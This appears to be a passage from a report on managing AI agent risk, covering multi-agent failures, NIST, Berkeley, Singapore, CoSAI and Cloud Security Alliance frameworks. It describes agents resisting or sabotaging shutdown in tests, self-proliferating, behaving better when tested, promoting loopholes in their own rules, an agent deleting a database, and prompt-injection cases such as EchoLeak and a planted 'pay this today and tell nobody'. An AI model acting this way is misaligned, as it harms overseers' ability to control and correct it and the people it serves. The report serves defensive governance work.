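Small changes to a prompt can also affect how well a group performs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide their requests so that the group could complete eight jobs. With one model, giving each agent a different number in its prompt raised the average from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Another model made the same choice whatever the prompt.

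Agents sometimes do act in the group's interest. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game in which players pay to avoid a shared loss, and most paid roughly their fair share. But they paid about the same when there was no risk, which suggests they were following a fixed habit more than responding to danger.

There is stronger evidence for a related problem, which is that groups of agents can fail to combine what each member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, and each agent also had facts the others lacked. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right.

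The evidence suggests that teams can behave much less safely than a single agent running the same model, and that nobody can yet predict from the single agent's results when this will happen.

### A payment that no agent checked

Suppose the architecture firm replaces its invoice agent with a team of three. One agent reads the invoice, another matches it to the order, and a third pays it. A fraudster sends an invoice for €4,800 that lists a new bank account.

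Tested alone on such invoices, each agent notices the changed account 95% of the time. The vendor might reason that all three would have to miss it, which should happen about once in 8,000 invoices:

0.05³ = 0.000125

But in the team, the reading agent leaves the account to the matching agent, which compares only amounts because the reader has already processed the invoice. The paying agent treats the invoice as approved. If each now checks the account only 20% of the time, the fraudster gets the money in about half of cases:

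0.8³ ≈ 0.51

The team's failure rate is ten times that of one agent working alone. It could be as high as 80%, because agents running the same model tend to skip the same checks.

The team's records might not show the problem. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate can send its plan to the lead for approval, but Anthropic says the software approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's commands still go through the usual permission checks. But in a payment system built this way, the paying agent could receive an invoice marked "approved" that no agent had examined.

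Making one agent responsible for the bank account and letting it stop the payment could bring the failure rate back to about 5%. A payment system that refuses any account the bookkeeper hasn't confirmed by telephone would catch the remaining failures.

The vendor could find the fault by sending 200 invoices with changed accounts through the whole team. It should expect about 100 wrong payments, whereas testing each agent separately would show only about 10 misses each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the same advice, to "test the system, not its components", in conditions close to actual use.

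Such tests can be expensive. A team of Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, in one run of 74 scenarios from *Worse Together*. A test on two hundred invoices would cost far less. Regardless of who is accountable when one agent delegates to another, only the company that assembles the team can run this test, and it must repeat it whenever it adds an agent or changes the model.

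## Risk frameworks written for agents: Berkeley's profile and Singapore's model framework

A company that builds or buys an agent can turn to a voluntary risk framework for advice on what to test, what to restrict and whom to put in charge. The best-known framework for AI, from the US standards institute NIST, dates from January 2023, before companies commonly sold agents. Two frameworks written for agents followed in 2026. Singapore launched its own in January, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The University of California, Berkeley, published an extension of NIST's framework in February.

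### NIST's four functions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. For its invoice agent, the architecture firm could take one action under each:

- Govern: set policies and assign responsibility. The firm decides that only one named partner may widen the agent's permissions.
- Map: work out where the system will operate and whom it could harm. The firm lists what the agent can reach and who would suffer from a wrong payment, including a genuine supplier who goes unpaid.
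- Measure: test the system and track the results. The firm disconnects the bank, runs 200 old invoices through the agent with a changed account number on 20 of them, and counts how many of the 20 it tries to pay.
- Manage: decide what to do about the risks and do it. The firm blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts and writes down how to cut off the agent's access to the bank.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework leaves the pass mark to the company.

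### The criticism that it predates agents

The four functions are general enough to cover an agent, so the criticism is mainly about a lack of detail. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), Berkeley's profile argues that existing frameworks concentrate on the model and may not deal adequately with tools, communication between agents and the systems around them. For example, a review of the invoice agent that looked only at the model would measure how often the model misreads an amount, but could easily leave out the access token for the bank.

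*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for auditors, offers some support. Its agent category matched well only with frameworks published in 2025 and 2026. The taxonomy describes itself as among the first of its kind to give agents their own category, so the gap also helps promote it.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026), a bank regulator, has since given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in payments. The framework has sections on human oversight and risk tiers for agents.

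### NIST's work on agents since then

NIST announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February to help industry write technical standards, encourage open protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and research agents' identity and security. Another stated aim is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so the initiative promotes agents as well as looking for ways to secure them.

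Agent identity lets a system tell which agent is making a request and on whose authority. When Railway received the request to delete PocketOS's database, the token was valid, but nothing showed that an agent was using it for a job nobody had assigned. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) requested comments on agent identity in a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, Booth (2026) followed with a blog post on how to design agent identity systems, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

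NIST's newer documents use "SI" where older ones used "AI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The new term also covers ordinary AI products.

NIST published two of these documents in November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, and listed the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need clarifying. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a new index for attacks on agents.

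| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Published in January 2023; voluntary |
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | Draft; NIST has summarised the comments and accepts new ones on a rolling basis |
| NIST's report on incident management | Published; records the views of workshop participants |
| NIST's classification of attacks | Draft; comments close on 18 December |
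| Berkeley's agent profile | Published in February 2026; voluntary |
| Singapore's model framework | Version 1.5 of 20 May 2026, updated on 5 June; voluntary, with more revisions planned |

A company that wants detailed advice on agents now will find more of it in the Berkeley and Singapore documents than in NIST's drafts.

### The risks in Berkeley's profile

A profile adapts a general framework to one technology or industry. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) had already written one for general-purpose models at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Five of the agent profile's six authors also worked on that one.

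The agent profile keeps NIST's four functions and adds risks that a chatbot has to a much smaller degree or not at all. PPC Land describes these among others:

- Errors that spread. One agent's false output becomes another agent's input, and the mistake gathers consequences on the way.
- Attacks that spread. A planted instruction can pass from agent to agent like a computer worm, and change its wording as it goes.
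- Leaks from memory. An agent that keeps notes between tasks holds more private data, for longer, than one that starts afresh.
- Loss of oversight. An agent can act faster than people can follow, or take steps that undermine a shutdown.
- Self-proliferation. An agent obtains resources and keeps itself running independently of its operator.
- Deception. A model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. The profile also imagines an agent that helps to draft its own safety rules and quietly promotes a version with loopholes.

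The first three could affect the architecture firm next week. The firm can do little about self-proliferation and deception. These are mainly problems for model makers, who can examine a model before anyone builds a product on it.

There is some evidence that models can resist shutdown. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026). Researchers set up such tests to see whether the behaviour can occur, so the result doesn't show how often commercial products resist shutdown.

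### Controls that grow with autonomy

Berkeley's profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. For the top two levels, it recommends emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions based on the agent's role. The profile is voluntary, although PPC Land writes that it "mandates" measures.

The profile also divides oversight into three tiers. Software monitors routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical matters. At the architecture firm, software could check every payment against the list of known accounts, the bookkeeper could look at any account that has changed, and the partners could decide whether to switch the agent back on after a wrong payment.

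When developers can't follow a model's reasoning well enough, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted by running it in an isolated environment, checking its plans before it carries them out, and limiting what it can affect outside that environment. These precautions don't imply that the agent is suspected of wrongdoing.

The profile advises companies to test a team of agents by comparing it with single agents working on parts of the same job and, where possible, with people. It also suggests simulating partial system failures, short deadlines and scarce resources. This advice came out months before the experiments in which teams did worse than one agent. The profile also advises companies to report incidents to public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which would make it easier to estimate how common incidents are.

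Autonomy alone is a poor guide to how much control a product needs. Copilot had little autonomy when the EchoLeak attack worked on it, so a company that tightened permissions only at L4 and L5 would not have tightened Copilot's. The profile partly avoids this mistake by recommending that any agent that handles sensitive data be given the least access it needs.

### Objections to Berkeley's checkpoints and shutdowns

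Stanford Law School published a sharp critique of the profile in March 2026. The critique calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agent risk but makes three objections to it.

Some of the profile's checkpoints depend on thresholds, such as how long an agent has worked unsupervised or how many requests it has sent to other software. Suppose the architecture firm's bookkeeper reviews the agent's work after every 50 requests. If the agent pays the fraudster with its twelfth request, the review comes too late. The critique recommends that a person approve sensitive actions before the agent takes them.

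Shutdown is also harder when an agent has handed work to other agents because, in the critique's words, "killing the parent does not recall the children." If the firm stops the agent that coordinates its invoice team, the paying agent may still hold a valid token and a list of payments to make. The firm would also have to revoke every token, and it should practise doing so. Binance had to build new procedures for revoking access while a theft was under way.

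The last objection is that an agent's scope changes as it works, so permissions fixed in advance may not fit. The critique calls for software that checks each action against the approved limits as the action happens.

The objection about thresholds is right, but the critique overstates how much the profile relies on reviews after the fact. According to PPC Land, the profile also recommends checking plans before execution and getting a person's approval for any communication with outsiders, and it covers partial shutdowns and secure delegation. The critique promotes its writer's own catalogue of 48 controls, which looks better if the profile seems vague. The third objection applies least to a narrow agent like the firm's, because its job doesn't change from one invoice to the next and its permissions can be fixed in advance, which makes them harder to widen with a planted instruction.

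### Singapore's four parts

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. It has four parts:

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, then limits what the agent can reach.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. It assigns responsibilities and decides which actions need a person's approval.
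3. Implement technical controls and processes. It builds in safeguards, tests the agent, introduces it gradually and monitors it.
4. Enable end-user responsibility. It tells users what the agent can do and whom to contact when it malfunctions, and trains the staff who work with it.

Version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It adds material on the risks of systems with several agents, advice on reviewing changes to an agent, and ways to check whether people are still paying attention to what they approve. It also covers the loss of skills in more detail. For example, if the bookkeeper stops processing invoices by hand and the agent fails two years later, the firm may have nobody who remembers how to pay the suppliers.

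IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt, as Crane did after the deletion at PocketOS. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in a fixed rule, such as harmful content, which another model may be better at detecting.

### What an agent can reach and how freely it acts

IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is everything the agent can do with its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The invoice agent could combine them in four ways:

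| | Fixed procedure or frequent approval | Chooses its own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small reach: can only read invoices | Extracts the amount and due date from each invoice | Searches old invoices to explain why a total looks wrong |
| Wide reach: mailbox, records and bank | Prepares payments for the bookkeeper to approve | Checks, corrects and pays invoices unaided |

The distinction is useful because a firm can reduce the risk by limiting either the agent's access or its freedom to choose how it acts. If the partners want the agent to work without interruption, they can take away its access to the bank. If they want it to make payments, they can require it to follow a fixed procedure.

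Broadly, an agent's reach determines how much damage a mistake can do, and its autonomy determines how likely a mistake is. IMDA's longer list of risk factors includes some that don't fit this simple division. Contact with outside systems affects both likelihood and damage, because an agent that reads strangers' email is more likely to encounter a planted instruction, and one that can send email has a way to leak data. IMDA also lists reversibility. A meeting booked for the wrong day is easy to move, but an email to a client or a signed contract may be impossible to take back.

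The framework gives no formula for combining the factors, so each organisation has to decide how to weigh, say, a small chance of an irreversible payment against frequent harmless errors.

### Who does what

IMDA divides the work inside an organisation among four groups. Leaders decide which uses to permit and what data agents may have. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security staff set minimum safeguards and try to break them, and users follow the rules and report problems. In a small architecture firm, a partner and the bookkeeper might fill all four roles, and nobody may be qualified to test for prompt injection. The firm would then have to buy the testing or choose a narrower product.

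IMDA divides the parties outside the organisation into model developers, platform providers, tool providers and the companies that build the finished system. The deployer stays accountable for what the agent does. IMDA therefore advises deployers to set terms for security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to look for features such as narrow access tokens and logs of every tool the agent used. If a vendor doesn't offer these, the deployer should find another product or give the agent less to do.

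This advice is sensible for a large buyer, but a firm with one bookkeeper can't renegotiate a cloud provider's terms. In practice, it can either accept the product as it is or keep it away from sensitive work.

### Advice on several agents

IMDA thinks using several agents can make a system safer, because each can have only the tools for its own part of the job. The agent that reads the architecture firm's mail wouldn't need access to the bank, which is close to what David C's rule requires.

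But using multiple agents creates new problems. A customer service agent may offer refunds to close complaints while an agent that protects revenue blocks the refunds. Pricing agents at competing companies may settle on high prices without anyone telling them to collude. An organisation can also lose track of how many agents it has, which IMDA calls agent sprawl.

IMDA's remedies include:

- a unique identity for each agent, recorded in a central list with its permissions;
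- permissions that expire, that agents can't pass on, and that don't exceed those of the person who granted them;
- messages between agents in a fixed format instead of free text, so that fewer stray instructions get through;
- limits on shared memory;
- tests of the whole system as well as of each agent.

A fixed format would help against the instruction planted in an invoice. If the agent reading the invoice can pass on only a supplier name, an amount and an account number, it has no field for "pay this today and tell nobody". A forged account number would still get through. The format also wouldn't prevent the failure in the sepsis experiment, where each agent left the final check to others. Testing the whole system could reveal that failure, but IMDA doesn't recommend the remedy that worked best in that experiment, which combined a named safety lead with a written specification.

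For accountability, IMDA wants every agent's identity tied to a person, a department or "a supervising agent". The last option is odd because a supervising agent can't answer to a supplier or a court, so the record should always lead to a person in the end.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agent risk, from least privilege to human oversight, and describes multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

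### Dayos sorts its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads each request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either deals with it or passes it to a person.

Before starting, Dayos scored every type of request on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Could anyone undo it? Could a person realistically review each step? The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

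| Tier | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 60% of requests | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the request once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2: 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Find the likely cause and propose a fix; an engineer approves it |
| 3: 10% | Changes to live software, security settings and permissions | Nothing |

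The method is simple enough for a small company to copy. Dayos also kept the agent out of the top tier altogether, rather than relying on approvals as a less cautious company might have.

The bottom tier is less convincing. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as low in severity and fully reversible. But a thief who poses as an employee and gets a new password can copy files within minutes, and a second reset can't undo that. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the thief would be the one confirming. It is also unclear how an access request in tier 1 differs from a permission change in tier 3. Dayos may well verify users before the agent acts, but the three questions don't cover whether a request is genuine. Adding a question about who might be asking would improve them.

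Dayos has a reviewer who regularly audits a selection of tier 1 decisions. How much this catches depends on the size of the selection. Suppose the agent resolves 600 requests between two audits and gets six of them wrong. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has only about a 41% chance of seeing even one of the six:

1 − (550/600)^6 ≈ 0.41

The reviewer also relies on a confidence score and the agent's recorded reasoning, which IMDA itself warns may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. Comparing each request with what changed in the system afterwards would be safer.

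### Which actions need a person's approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database it has no reason to use, and for any actions users specify, such as purchases above a certain amount.

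An approval limit based on amount is easy to set up but can fail badly. If the architecture firm required approval only above €5,000, the fraudster's invoice for €4,800 would go through without approval. A rule that also required approval for every payment to a new or changed bank account would catch it.

Requiring approval for everything would be worse in a different way, because of the time it would take. If the agent takes eight steps on each of 200 invoices a month, the bookkeeper gets 1,600 requests. At 30 seconds each, they would take more than 13 hours, probably more than the agent saves. Approving only the payments would take an hour and 40 minutes.

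IMDA also advises keeping the approval request short and making the risk clear, instead of showing long logs. For a high-risk action, the organisation can make the person write a reason before approving. For example, if a bookkeeper has to write down whom she telephoned about a new bank account, she would have to lie to approve it without calling.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses several of these ideas. It can read files without approval but needs approval to change them, which lasts only for the session. It explains complex commands in plain language before the user approves them. Users can permanently approve a type of command for a project, but CodeBuddy can require approval again if a later command looks riskier. A safeguard like this might have helped at PocketOS if the software had flagged the deletion request as risky.

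### Why people approve too readily

People tend to trust a system that has been right many times (automation bias), and they stop reading requests when there are too many (alert fatigue). IMDA also mentions human-like design as an influence, and the speed of agents adds to the problem.

Experience at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, fits this account. GovTech gave coding agents to its own staff in October 2025, before extending them to other agencies, and learned from the first phase that approvals put too much mental load on the people giving them. It responded by letting staff run the agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where an agent can carry out some commands without asking. The case study shows that GovTech considered the burden worth fixing, but it includes no approval rates, so it does not show how often people approved without looking. The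 sandbox is still a good solution because it limits the damage whether or not anyone is paying attention.

IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to decide (the response time). A low override rate may mean that people approve everything, and a very short response time may mean that they aren't reading the proposals.

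Both need careful interpretation. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 200 payments a month and 2% of them are wrong. A perfect bookkeeper would reject four in an average month, and one who noticed only half the errors would reject two. But the number of errors varies by chance, so the perfect bookkeeper would reject two or fewer in about 24% of months. The firm would need many months of data to tell the two bookkeepers apart. The override rate could also fall because a better model makes fewer mistakes.

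Response times give a quicker warning in clear cases. Nobody can compare an account number with an invoice in two seconds, so a typical time of two seconds means the check isn't happening. A typical time of 40 seconds proves much less, because the bookkeeper may have been on the phone.

The bookkeeping bureau could measure the same thing more directly by planting errors in invoices to test its reviewers. It would have to make sure that nobody pays the altered invoices.

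IMDA also recommends denying an agent permission by default if the approval system fails or the supervisor can't be reached. For an agent that pays invoices, this would delay some payments, but late payments usually cost less than wrong ones. For an agent that controls a hospital's heating, doing nothing could be more dangerous than acting without approval, so its designers would need a safe fallback.

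### Logging and monitoring

Both frameworks recommend recording what an agent does. IMDA advises organisations to decide first what the logs are for, such as stopping an agent in time or investigating afterwards. It also advises them to prioritise risky actions like payments and database changes. The log should cover what users asked, which tools the agent called and how the model reasoned. Software can then raise an alarm when an agent tries to open something it has no permission for, or repeats the same request too often.

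Each type of alarm needs a planned response. A minor alarm can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should stop the agent until a person has looked into it. Without such a plan, a log of the architecture firm's fraudulent payment would mainly be useful for investigating the fraud afterwards.

The frameworks differ in emphasis on how long to keep records. IMDA wants records of failures protected from deletion so that investigators can rely on them. Berkeley's profile, in PPC Land's account, recommends logging only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting it and setting a maximum retention period. It warns that comprehensive logs can amount to continuous surveillance. For example, an agent that reads a firm's email will record a good deal about the firm's staff and clients.

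A firm can satisfy both fairly easily. It could keep a permanent record that the agent opened a particular email at 10:04 and sent €4,800 to a particular account, but delete its copy of the email's text after a few months. Investigators would lose some detail but could still trace the payment.

### How the two frameworks compare

Berkeley's profile has the wider scope. It covers model makers as well as users, and it deals with catastrophic risks such as agents that help to develop biological weapons, so a company that trains its own models has more reason to read it. The architecture firm would get more from Singapore's framework, which is easier for an ordinary company to use because the company starts from a particular task and works out what the agent needs for it.

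Neither framework is specific enough to settle a dispute. Berkeley's profile ties some controls to autonomy levels, but people can disagree about a product's level. Singapore's framework describes its two factors clearly but leaves the scoring to companies, so a company like Dayos can put password resets in the safest tier.

The joint guidance from six national cyber-security agencies advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks, and in this respect it is stricter than Singapore's framework. IMDA includes a case study of an agent that pays salaries. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, issues the agent a new authorisation before each monthly payroll that caps the total. The agent never sees employees' bank details, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation. Under Singapore's framework, a firm could use such an agent with similar limits, whereas the agencies would advise it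 to wait. Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, so its controls are probably better than most payroll departments could build.

The two documents also rely on different evidence. Berkeley's profile draws on research into models' behaviour, and states that many methods for measuring agents' risks are underdeveloped. Singapore's framework draws mostly on case studies volunteered by companies, which seldom volunteer their failures. The results they report are usually savings in time or money. Cyber Sierra, for example, reports that its agent cut the time spent on a questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

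In the most informative case study in Singapore's framework, Google and several government agencies tested computer-use agents on tasks such as applying for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that it should have left out of the application. In another test, the agent sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to. The results gave the testers specific problems to fix.

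### Whether following a framework reduces incidents

None of Singapore's case studies compares incidents before and after a company adopted the framework, or compares that company with a similar one that didn't. This is to be expected because the framework is less than a year old. PPC Land's account of Berkeley's profile doesn't mention such a comparison either.

A convincing study would have to be large. If 2% of companies with agents suffered a serious incident each year and a framework halved this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for careful companies, which are more likely to adopt a framework and might have had fewer incidents anyway.

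Individual controls are much easier to test. When Paliskara and colleagues stopped an agent from placing group orders while it had unread messages, more orders met the user's request. An organisation could run similar tests on approvals or narrow tokens by planting errors and counting how many get through. An organisation that introduces agents in phases, as GovTech did, could also randomly choose which teams get a new control first and compare their errors with those of the teams still waiting.

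## Dividing responsibility between providers and customers: the CoSAI and Cloud Security Alliance models

Risk frameworks describe how to manage an agent's risks, but when four companies supply its parts, each can easily assume that another is doing that work. The original shared responsibility models for cloud computing name only two parties, the provider and its customer. In 2026, two industry groups published models that name more parties. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors include employees of Cisco, Intel and Meta, published its model in May. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, followed in June.

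Both models depend on the difference between responsibility and accountability. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) defines the responsible party as whoever performs a task and the accountable party as whoever must answer for the result. At the architecture firm, the bookkeeper may be responsible for checking a new account number while a partner is accountable for the payment. Who bears the loss is a separate question that depends on contracts and court rulings.

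### CoSAI's layers and roles

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers:

- Business and usage: the organisation's rules for AI and the regulations it has to meet.
- Information: the data that the system uses, including whatever employees paste into outside AI tools.
- Application: the product around the model, with its access controls and safety checks.
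- Platform: the services that host and run models.
- Model provider: the training, testing and documentation of the model itself.

Eight roles share the work on these layers. CoSAI matches each one to a role in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms.

| CoSAI's role | What it does | Role in ISO/IEC 22989, according to CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains, tests and documents models | AI producer |
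| Application developer | Builds a product on a model | AI provider; also an AI customer of its own suppliers |
| Agent platform provider | Supplies the software that runs an agent's planning and tools | AI partner |
| AI platform provider | Supplies computing power and services for models | AI partner; also an AI provider to application developers |
| Model serving | Runs the model securely while it answers requests | AI partner |
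| Data provider | Supplies data for training, testing or use | AI partner |
| AI system governance | Sets rules and acceptable risks, and checks compliance | AI customer; also a relevant authority if it enforces regulations |
| AI system user | Uses the product and reports problems | AI customer |

In CoSAI's reading of the standard, an AI producer develops and trains models, an AI provider deploys a system for end users, and an AI customer uses or acquires one. The standard's term "AI partner" covers four of the eight roles, so a contract that used only that term would not show whether a company supplied data or ran the agent.

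One company can have several roles. The architecture firm that buys an invoice agent has the last two, and it would also be the application developer if it built the agent itself. None of the roles is for people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as a patient whose note an AI scribe drafts. Their absence is understandable because the framework lists duties and the patient has none, but it leaves the framework dealing mainly with who repairs a fault and much less with who owes the patient an explanation.

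### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI's main example is a customer service chatbot with access to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past its safeguards, and it discloses personal data. CoSAI gives each of four parties a separate failure to answer for:

- The model provider answers for the model's weakness to prompt injection and for documenting that weakness.
- The platform provider answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage spreads.
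- The application developer answers for the safeguards, the checks on input and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could read and having a plan for incidents.

In a post introducing the framework, CoSAI (2026) says that without it, the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. With the list, an investigator can look for the control that failed. For example, if a shop decided that its chatbot needed only delivery dates, but the developer connected it through an account that could also read home addresses, the developer's access control failed. If the shop never decided what the chatbot needed, the first failure was the shop's.

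The developer and the shop could probably fix their faults within days, but the model provider can only reduce the weakness and describe it honestly. Customers will struggle to use even an honest description because, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points out, nobody independently verifies companies' own tests of resistance to prompt injection.

### Exactly one accountable party

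CoSAI's central rule is that every activity should have exactly one accountable party. Its summary table seems to break that rule. The table covers four ways of buying AI: finished applications such as Microsoft's Copilot, managed platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, agent platforms such as CrewAI Enterprise, and rented infrastructure on which the customer runs its own model. These are the entries for the customer:

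| Layer | Finished application | Managed platform | Agent platform | Rented infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

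Of the customer's 20 entries, 11 are "shared" and seven are "customer-owned". All 20 of the provider's entries are "provider-managed", including those for the seven that are "customer-owned". CoSAI defines "provider-managed" as the provider owning and operating the layer, and "customer-owned" as the customer having full accountability for it, so taken literally, both parties own those seven.

CoSAI recommends that a company split a layer into components and make one party accountable for each. In the application layer of an invoice agent on an agent platform, for example, the vendor can be accountable for a screen that clearly shows the bookkeeper what she is approving, and the architecture firm for the list of suppliers the agent may pay. "Shared" then means that the parties divide the layer between them, not that both are accountable for all of it.

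The framework's more detailed tables assign exactly one accountable party to each of 17 components, from user training to computing infrastructure. The customer is accountable for seven, the application developer and the model provider for four each, and an AI service provider and the cloud provider for one each. The rule therefore works fairly well if a company uses the detailed tables and ignores the summary.

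Some of the assignments are doubtful. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data), while the application developer is responsible but not accountable. If a developer fine-tuned a model on faulty medical notes, the model provider would have to answer for data it may never have seen.

Another table assigns responsibility for each kind of text in a prompt. For a managed platform, it marks retrieved documents as "shared" and doesn't divide the responsibility further, though text planted by outsiders often gets in through these documents. For a finished application, it makes the application developer responsible for retrieved documents. That makes sense for EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, because Microsoft built Copilot.

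Splitting responsibility for a layer also creates gaps that neither party covers. Suppose the vendor's agent flags every new supplier and the firm checks every flagged invoice, but neither the vendor nor the firm has thought about an existing supplier with a new bank account. The €4,800 can then go to a fraudster even though both have done their part. CoSAI makes the governance role responsible for assigning accountability across all the layers. The customer normally holds that role, so it would have to answer for whatever nobody assigned.

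This is defensible because the customer is often the only party that can see the whole arrangement. But CoSAI seems to have a large organisation in mind, unlike the architecture firm, which has one bookkeeper. CoSAI's first-year plan includes a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers.

### Accountability at six levels of autonomy

CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5 on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. As an agent gains autonomy, accountability for its behaviour moves from the customer to the companies that built it.

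| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do | CoSAI's example | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carries out the task | Provide information | Search | User or customer |
| L1 | Starts each action | Take single steps | Code completion | User or customer |
| L2 | Approves plans | Act after approval | Drafting documents | Application developer |
| L3 | Monitors actively | Act within set limits | Automated testing | Application developer |
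| L4 | Handles exceptions | Act alone in one area | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agent platform provider |
| L5 | Reviews afterwards | Make decisions across areas | Research agents | Application developer and agent platform provider |

The reasoning is that a person who starts every action can stop a bad one, while a person who reads about actions afterwards depends on limits that somebody else built. At L4 and L5, the customer stays accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when it must hand over to a person. For L5, CoSAI also advises customers to write the agent platform provider's accountability into the contract.

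The last two rows contradict the one-party rule more seriously than the summary table does. CoSAI explicitly describes accountability at these levels as shared. In its post on the framework, CoSAI tries to divide that accountability, using the example of an agent that negotiates contracts with suppliers. The agent platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the guardrails, and the customer for the business rules. This division works if one of the three is faulty. But if no guardrail or business rule covered delivery terms, the agent could agree to terms that no sensible buyer would accept even though the software ran properly. Two companies would then be accountable for the result, although no component had failed. The detailed tables don't help either, because the agent platform provider is not accountable for any of the 17 components.

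The customer can often choose the level, too. If the bookkeeper turns off approval for payments, the invoice agent moves from L2 to L4 and a second company becomes accountable for its behaviour. The firm shouldn't be able to reduce its own share of responsibility by supervising less. CoSAI's rule about boundaries probably prevents this, since turning off approval is a decision about boundaries, but the framework would be clearer if it covered this case explicitly.

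An agent's real level may differ from the one in its settings. Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, cites Anthropic's finding that developers approved 93% of a coding agent's permission requests. Pik takes this as evidence that they approved without reading, but most of the requests may have been harmless ones that a careful reader would also have approved. If developers have stopped reading, an agent set to L2 works more like one at L4.

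The levels also don't measure how much harm an agent can do. CoSAI wants customers to test an L4 agent's emergency stop every month or after each deployment, and an L2 agent's override every quarter. Customers would therefore test an agent that compiles a weekly sales report on its own more often than one that pays invoices after approval.

CoSAI also gives example response times for stopping an agent, including about ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. When an agent acts that fast, a limit that blocks the action beforehand is far more useful than a person with a stop button.

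### The Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on an earlier list of 247 control objectives for AI. The Alliance had divided those objectives among five supply-chain roles: the cloud service provider, the model provider, the orchestrated service provider (which combines AI services for others to build on), the application provider and the AI customer.

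The new model applies this division to a ten-layer description of an agent, which a companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), sorts into three groups:

- Layers 1–3: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge.
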